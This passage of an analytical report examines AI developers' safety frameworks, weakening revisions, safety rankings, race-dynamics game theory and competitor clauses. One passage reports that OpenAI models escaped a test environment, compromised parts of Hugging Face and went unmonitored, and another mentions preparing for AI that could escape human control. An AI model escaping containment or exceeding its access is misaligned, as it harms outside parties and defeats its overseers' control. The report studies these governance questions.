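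The exact rates are less certain than the finding that the changes mostly weakened commitments. Counting changed sections of a document instead of commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the repeat checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, but their results still showed mostly weakening.

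Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying a framework. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show much about the law's effect. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong requirement because a company can explain the purpose of a revision without listing what it changed. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would show the changes automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

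### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index covers more of a company's behaviour than the framework studies do. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public material and a survey of the companies. On the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+) and Mistral lowest with 0.33 (F). No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI that could escape human control.

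According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and hold the bottom four places. They may have worse safety practices, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to credit.

Mistral told AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. Some safeguards, such as monitoring use, are harder to apply once a model is on someone else's computer. But this cannot fully explain why Mistral ranked last, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models and scored higher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

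Another objection is that a campaigning organisation runs the Index. The Future of Life Institute describes its work as "fighting for a human future" and invites website visitors to take action. It says the Index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads the advocacy group Encode. The institute's outlook probably has the most influence on what the Index grades. A company that considers existential risk remote will do badly in an area devoted to it, however well it manages ordinary harms. But the institute names its reviewers and publishes the evidence they used, so a company that thinks a grade is unfair can point to the specific error.

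The Index's ranking also resembles those of researchers who used different criteria:

| Developer | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
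| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The agreement among the three rankings makes it less likely that the institute's politics alone produced its results. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure. The order below them depends more on the method. For example, Meta scores slightly higher than Google on its framework but much lower in the Index. However, all three rankings draw on many of the same public documents and would share any error that came from them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

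### What public documents leave out

A company that documents its safety work publicly will score better on all these measures than one that does the same work privately. In the White House study, a zero meant that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Secrecy can also be good practice, since publishing how a company protects its model weights might help a thief. Some evidence, such as the unredacted frameworks that the AI Office receives, may never reach outside reviewers.

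Scores can also be too high, because a company can publish an impressive framework and ignore it, and an outsider may not notice without an audit. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which may lead companies to keep their promises or to promise less. If they promise less, their scores would fall even if their safety work had not changed.

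The studies provide the least evidence on whether companies keep a commitment when doing so is expensive. To find out, a researcher would need to know what tests showed before a release, what the framework required at that point, and what the company then did. Public decisions occasionally provide part of this information. NDTV reported that in April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model could expose security vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably gave up some sales, but NDTV did not report whether a prior commitment required the restriction or whether the company would have chosen it anyway.

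### Drift without disaster

Companies may loosen their standards without anyone deciding to be reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She found that a practice that breaks safety rules can come to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

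Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They identify four causes:

- Pressure to release products makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Each release without a catastrophe seems to show that the existing precautions are sufficient.
- Division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them.
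- Outside oversight loses its independence. In AI, developers largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

If so, a company could remain a signatory to a shared standard and complete and document every test it had promised, while gradually accepting worse results.

The historical cases that Barkett and colleagues use, which are Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, cannot show how likely this is. All three ended in disaster, so they leave out organisations that drifted in a similar way and then corrected themselves. The researchers concede that "consistency is not proof" and that companies' revisions of their frameworks could equally reflect learning. A developer may discover, for example, that a threshold was badly designed or that a test raised false alarms.

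They propose using the timing of revisions to separate the two explanations. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds better specified or stronger. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and make the language more permissive. Zhu's finding that weakening outnumbers strengthening fits the second prediction, but Zhu did not match the revisions to either kind of event. There are exceptions, such as Google DeepMind's most recent revision, which strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated six.

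Two details fit the drift account less well. First, if warnings and changes were merely getting lost between departments, companies should overlook changes that strengthen their commitments about as often as changes that weaken them. They don't, and Zhu thinks this imbalance fits better with organisations that show formal rules to outsiders while acting differently inside. Second, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, in 2026, it published extensive reasons, so that decision was deliberate.

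A company that knowingly traded safety for speed would also loosen its rules after a rival's launch, so timing alone would not show that normalisation was the cause. Confirming that would take records of what people inside the company believed. The strongest evidence would be a series of release decisions in which similar test results caused alarm at first and little discussion later, with staff citing the earlier uneventful releases as their reason. Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting testimony from researchers who have left, several of whom have described standards eroding in this way. But people who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think that standards have slipped, so their accounts would need checking against internal test reports and minutes from the time.

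## How competition changes the choice between safety and speed

A company that loosens its safety rules after a rival's launch may still want every developer to be careful, but conclude that being careful alone would be a mistake. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when that conclusion is right.

### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose two developers are about to release competing models, and each can either test its model properly or cut its tests short. If both test properly, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cuts its tests short, it launches first and gets 4, while its rival gets 0. If both do, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. Any company that cuts its tests short also has a penalty, k, subtracted from its payoff. The penalty represents the harm the company suffers as a result, such as lost customers, an accident or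 a fine.

| Payoff to your company | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| You are safe | 3 | 0 |
| You cut corners | 4 − k | 2 − k |

Against a safe rival, safety pays better if 3 is more than 4 − k, so k must exceed 1. Against a rival that cuts corners, safety pays better if 0 is more than 2 − k, so k must exceed 2. That leaves three cases:

- **k below 1: a prisoner's dilemma.** Cutting corners pays better whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore do it and get 2 − k each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been safe.
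- **k between 1 and 2: an assurance game.** Each company does best by matching its rival. If both are safe, neither wants to change, but the same is true if both cut corners.
- **k above 2: safety is best whatever the rival does.** Neither company needs to think about the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing a company that its rival will be safe doesn't help, because the company then earns 4 − k by cutting corners, which is more than the 3 it earns by being safe. In the assurance game, the company's best choice depends on whether it believes its rival will be safe. If k = 1.5, for example, cutting corners earns 2.5 against a safe rival and 0.5 against a careless one. If p is the chance that the rival is safe, being safe earns 3p on average and cutting corners earns 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 2p + 0.5. Being safe therefore earns more only if p is greater than one half.

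A company that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will also choose safety has an expected payoff of 1.8 from safety and 1.7 from cutting corners. At 40 percent, the payoffs are 1.2 and 1.3. Two companies with the same costs and the same concern for the public could therefore make opposite decisions about the same standard because one trusts its rival slightly more.

For any k between 1 and 2, a company needs the chance that its rival is safe to exceed 2 − k before it chooses safety. It must be more than 80 percent confident in its rival when k is 1.2, but only more than 20 percent confident when k is 1.8. A penalty too small to force anyone to be safe can still lower the confidence a company needs. Competitor clauses follow the logic of the assurance game.

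### Why knowing your rivals' abilities can raise the danger

The two companies above are equals, and each is either safe or not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allowed for teams of different ability and for any degree of caution. Their race to build the first very powerful AI works as follows:

1. Each team gets a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
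2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

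Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They did so for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Setting µ to 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
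|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Wherever the table shows any risk, more enmity increases it, and so does adding teams. More surprisingly, information can also increase the risk. At µ = 2, two hostile teams have no chance of disaster when they know nothing about either team's capabilities, but a 42 percent chance when they can see each other's capabilities.

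A team that knows nothing about either team's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly makes it a little more likely to win, but also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. At µ = 2 the gain and the loss exactly cancel, so the team has no reason to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it rarely suffers from the extra risk, while cutting safety still improves its chances. With two hostile teams, a team whose capability is 0.4 out of 2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

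When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. The leader can add precautions only until the second team would find it worthwhile to undercut it on safety. If two hostile teams are 0.4 apart in capability, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and if they are almost level, the leader takes almost no precautions.

There are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a less capable team that took risks.

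### Rivals that can respond

The teams in that model choose their safety level once, but real developers watch each other for years and can slow down or speed up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. They asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

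In their game, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because the firm's existing capabilities stay above the threshold until the threshold catches up.

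The results fall into the same three cases as the game with the penalty. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leading firm stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are possible. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing, but a race would still be possible even if safety research moved almost as fast as development.

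Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals' progress is dangerous because teams cannot punish a rival for speeding up, so the information only shows them how close the race is. When firms can respond, the same information discourages speeding up, because a firm that knows its rival will notice has less to gain from it.

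A standard that requires developers to publish the results of capability tests lets rivals see how close they are to one another. This could tempt them to cut corners, but it also makes it harder to break an agreement unnoticed. Sharing information about precautions is less of a problem, because a developer can tell a rival how much time its outside testers had without revealing how good its next model is.

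Even a firm that can observe its rivals has several reasons to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three of them: the firm values profits now over profits later, part of the danger it creates falls on others, and it wants to beat its rivals. The first two would remain even if the firm didn't care about winning, so ending a race wouldn't necessarily slow development to a safe speed. The paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when an industry's fixed total of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed.

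### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that imitate one another instead of calculating their best move. A hundred virtual developers race in pairs, and strategies that earn more attract more imitators. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying its rival's choice from the previous round.

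In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. Developers share a modest benefit each round, and the first to finish the race takes a much larger prize, which is split if they finish together. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability r of suffering a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the probability is proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time. As a simple form of monitoring, an unsafe developer may also be found out in any round and earn nothing for that round.

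When the finish is near and the prize is large, the outcome depends mostly on s and r. Two unsafe developers share the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the pair if s(1 − r) is less than 1, or equivalently if r is greater than 1 − 1/s.

The condition for imitation to favour safety is stricter. A safe developer must do better than an unsafe one against a mixture of half safe and half unsafe rivals. The safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, at s times the speed and with probability 1 − r of keeping it. Imitation therefore favours safety only if 3s(1 − r) is less than 1, so r must be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast,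 this threshold is 78 percent, compared with 33 percent for the earlier one.

| Risk of a setback (s = 1.5) | Better for developers as a group | What imitation leads to | Effect of regulation that enforces safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful, because it slows development that benefits them |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

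Developers need regulation only in the middle zone, where it stops them from doing what they would all regret. When more than two developers race, that zone grows and the zone in which regulation is unnecessary disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. Adding the conditionally safe strategy changes little when the finish is near, because a developer that sees its rival cut corners is already behind.

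If the end of the race is far away, the benefits earned along the way matter more than the prize, and the risk of being caught neglecting safety matters more than speed. Safe strategies therefore usually prevail. Han and colleagues even find cases in which developers are too cautious for their collective good and should be encouraged to take risks.

These recommendations depend on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average earnings of the developers in the race. In their model, a setback harms only the unsafe developer or, in an extension, the other developers too, but never anyone outside the race. If the setback were a cyberattack on hospitals, a 30 percent risk could be worthwhile for the developers but intolerable for everyone else, and regulation would do harm under fewer conditions or none.

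In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race in which safe developers could slow unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to share research with them, or help other safe developers go faster. Either action also slowed the developer who took it. When the prize was large enough, punishment that stopped both developers made safe development prevail throughout the middle zone. But punishment could hold back useful innovation when the risk was low. In several scenarios, rewards sped up safe developers without that drawback.

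### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against a stranger. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more within the round. Two unsafe players got 2 units each, and two safe players got 1 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent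 chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize.

Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under a maximum risk of 60 percent had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

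Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but in the regression sample the rate was about 56 percent in both groups. They also expected a participant's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe, but it did not.

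The first failure is striking because the payoffs gave people a strong reason to behave differently at the two risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that both the 60 and 90 percent risks would produce an assurance game if players could only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Their payoffs imply that players should be safe at 60 percent only if the chance that their rival will be safe is above 68 percent, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough. Participants who calculated this way would have been much safer at the higher risk.

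The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, more often than the other two groups. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which accounted for participants' backgrounds and, in most versions, the course of the race.

When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that participants tended to play Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the simplest regression that includes the rival's last move, the coefficient on that move is 0.863. This means the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of playing it divided by the chance of not playing it) were about 2.4 times as high (e^0.863) after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. A participant with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe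 move would therefore have about a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

The size of this effect depends on the analysis. In two fuller regressions, the coefficients for participants who had just played Safe themselves are 0.640 and 0.607 (odds ratios of about 1.9 and 1.8). In the type of model the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the coefficient is 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.3), just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions to a rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on everything that came before it, so none of these figures isolates cause and effect.

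The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just played Safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fuller regressions. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again.

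Company boards probably wouldn't behave like these participants. The average participant was 28 years old and played for a bonus of at most £5, with two minutes for each decision. Nobody had shareholders, lawyers or a reputation to protect, and nobody expected to meet the same rival again. A board decides as a group, usually with more than one competitor in mind, and its mistakes can harm people who had no part in the decision. The participants also knew exactly what their rival had done in the last round, whereas a developer can see a competitor's new model but often has to guess how thoroughly the competitor tested it.

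These differences could make boards react less or more to a rival than the participants did. A company with a reputation to protect may hesitate to copy a reckless competitor, but a company that stands to lose billions has more reason to fear falling behind than someone playing for £2. People also often copy the other player's last move in other experiments on cooperation, so responding in kind is unlikely to be specific to this sample. Language models cannot stand in for the missing executives, because when *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading models play the same race, their strategies were more extreme than people's.

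Surveys of experts concern real developers, but they measure opinion rather than behaviour. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. They ranked competition between developers or states among the five most severe of 24 risks, and gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" precautions, the figure fell to 7 percent. The researchers deliberately left those precautions vague, so the drop indicates that the experts think the risk can be reduced, but it doesn't show which measures they think would reduce it.

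### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make companies more likely to take precautions in the expectation that others will too. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They use "cooperation" to mean that companies compete without giving up on safety.

Each factor corresponds to one part of the two-company game. The table starts from k = 1.5, where a company needs to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival.

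| Factor | What changes in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company's estimate that its rival is safe rises from 40% to 60% | The estimate passes the 50% threshold |
| Shared upside | Being safe together pays 3.5 instead of 3 | The threshold falls to 33% |
| Low exposure | Being safe alone pays 0.25 instead of 0 | The threshold falls to 33% |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone pays 2 instead of 2.5 | The threshold falls to 33% |
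| Shared downside | Cutting corners together pays 0.25 instead of 0.5 | The threshold falls to 33% |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that switched had little exposure to competitors that didn't, because those competitors could no longer sell their products there. Makers of USB connectors gain little by breaking the standard, because a connector with a different shape won't fit most devices. American nuclear companies set up a joint safety body because they faced a shared downside: the Three Mile Island accident had damaged trust in all of them.

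Some of these examples fit frontier AI better than others. The EU's AI Act could lower exposure as the solder rule did, because its duties apply to every provider in the European market. But a developer that neglects safety elsewhere can still gain customers, data and staff there, and may then use them to compete in Europe. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the badly shaped connector, because a model whose developer skipped safety tests still works well with other companies' software.

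Trust may be the easiest factor for companies to change on their own. OpenAI suggests that they disclose how much they invest in safety, commit publicly to high standards and work together on safety benchmarks. These steps help only if rivals believe what they are told. Zhu found that companies often fail to disclose changes to their frameworks, which is a problem for cooperation as well as public scrutiny because competitors read the same announcements as the public. Mistrust can also spread. If one company stops taking precautions because it doubts another, a third has more reason to doubt. OpenAI points out that trust can spread in the same way.

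Askell and colleagues reached their list by reasoning about incentives and did not test it on companies. The experiment did not test it either, because it varied only the risk to the winner and gave participants no way to make promises or check each other's precautions.

### Whether safety wins customers

One objection is that customers want safe products. Few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. If buyers reward careful developers, competition should push companies towards safety, and a shared standard would mostly require what is already profitable.

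In the game, customers like these increase k. If enough of them would leave a careless company, k passes 2 and the race ends. Askell and colleagues accept that markets can work this way, but only if customers know how safe a product is and the company bears the cost of the harm it causes. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier AI. Most chatbot users can't check how safe a model is, just as airline passengers can't check the software that helps fly their plane. Without reliable information, chatbot users can't pay more for the safer model.

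The second condition fails when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the owners. With the gravest AI risks, customers and victims overlap less. A safeguard would disappoint a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, and the victims may never have used the product. Microsoft recognised a similar problem with facial recognition, arguing that others could misuse the technology and calling for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards.

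*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that the objection holds for some companies but not others. The paper models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the companies that sell the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that provides the model may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit of a safer model without fully paying for it.

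Frontier developers are often in the second group, since many other businesses build on their models. But they also sell chatbots directly to the public, so they have some of the first group's incentives. Competition for customers is therefore most likely to improve the kinds of safety users notice, such as whether a chatbot gives offensive or false answers. Competition gives a developer much less reason to spend weeks checking for a rare danger to outsiders.

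The objection is stronger against the value of being first. In the race models, the winner gains a great deal, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better. They can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. If that is true of AI, a developer that delays a launch for another month of testing loses less than it would in these models, and the payoff of 4 for being the only one to cut corners is too high.

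## How rival developers judge one another's safety practices

In an assurance game, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rivals are to be careful. Real developers judge this from incomplete evidence. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had earlier paused training its most capable models without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that the company wants common standards partly so that developers who put safety first don't lose ground to those who don't.

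### What a competitor can see

A developer can read its rivals' safety frameworks and the system cards they publish with new models. A framework shows what a company says it will do, though the company may revise it without announcing the change. System cards, which report test results and describe safeguards, are closer to evidence of what the company has done. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that public statements about a model may be incomplete, rely on tests that other companies don't use, or exaggerate what the model can do.

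Once a rival releases a model, anyone with access can test its safeguards. The safeguards have failed if the model explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen, but a refusal doesn't show how hard a determined attacker would have to work, or everything the developer did before release. Two companies can reach the same level of protection with different techniques, so a tester who doesn't find a familiar safeguard may wrongly conclude that the rival has no safeguard.

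Employees who change jobs or speak publicly provide some information about a company's internal practices, though their contracts affect how much they can say. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date, and few employees see all of a company's safety work.

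Rivals see much less of unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not admit until August that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI then required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. Its competitors can read about this added computing, but OpenAI cannot easily find out whether they devote a similar amount to monitoring.

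Security is just as hard to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's commentary on the 2025 version, concluded that the general principles OpenAI had published were not enough to assess the company's level of security.

Outsiders usually learn about missed or inadequate tests only if the company reports them. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. A competitor that did not disclose similar lapses would have looked more reliable.

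Even a developer with full access to a model can be unsure how dangerous it is, as Anthropic was when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. A competitor trying to judge the same model would have had far less information.

### What the competitor clauses allow

Several developers nevertheless have competitor clauses, which require them to make such judgements. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had safety frameworks in October 2025, and that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared their own risks with those of competitors' models. The table also includes Anthropic's later policy.

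| Developer and version | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities but no comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim |
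| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it can |
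| Anthropic, July 2026 | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model can do nothing meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security | It may adjust the level of security it recommends |
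| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophic scenario could occur without Meta's model, for example because another model would be enough | Meta doesn't have to rate its own model "critical", the rating that would make it stop development |
| xAI, as of October 2025 | GovAI did not identify a competitor clause | None |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, and Meta revised its own that year.

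Competitor clauses became broader and more common within about two years. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar clauses in the first half of 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework singled out its clause.

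Google DeepMind's original wording was the broadest, stating that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025, but still says that some safeguards are of limited use to society unless the whole industry applies them.

The clauses also differ in what happens when a company doesn't know enough about its rivals. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it can lower its safeguards, so if it can't find out, it has to keep them. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so if it can't tell, neither promise applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

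Anthropic's two promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted this arrangement on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, was the first frontier safety framework by any developer. In it, according to PC Gamer, Anthropic pledged to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0. It also turned several demanding safeguards it had promised to apply itself into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong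 enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the pledge because of what it expected its competitors to do.

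Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before they finish.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
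- Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest standard for protecting model weights is not currently achievable and will probably need help from national security agencies.

The announcement also credits the old policy with some success. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. If so, developers copied a competitor's visible precautions and could just as easily follow it in relaxing them.

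In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They think version 3.0 makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to a high risk but defends the release won't provoke the same reaction as a broken pledge to pause, which would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

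But Williams and Freund became more favourable as they studied the policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, since the previous version had a competitor clause in a footnote that made its promises conditional. Openly dropping the pledge seemed better to them than keeping it with the footnote, because keeping both would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

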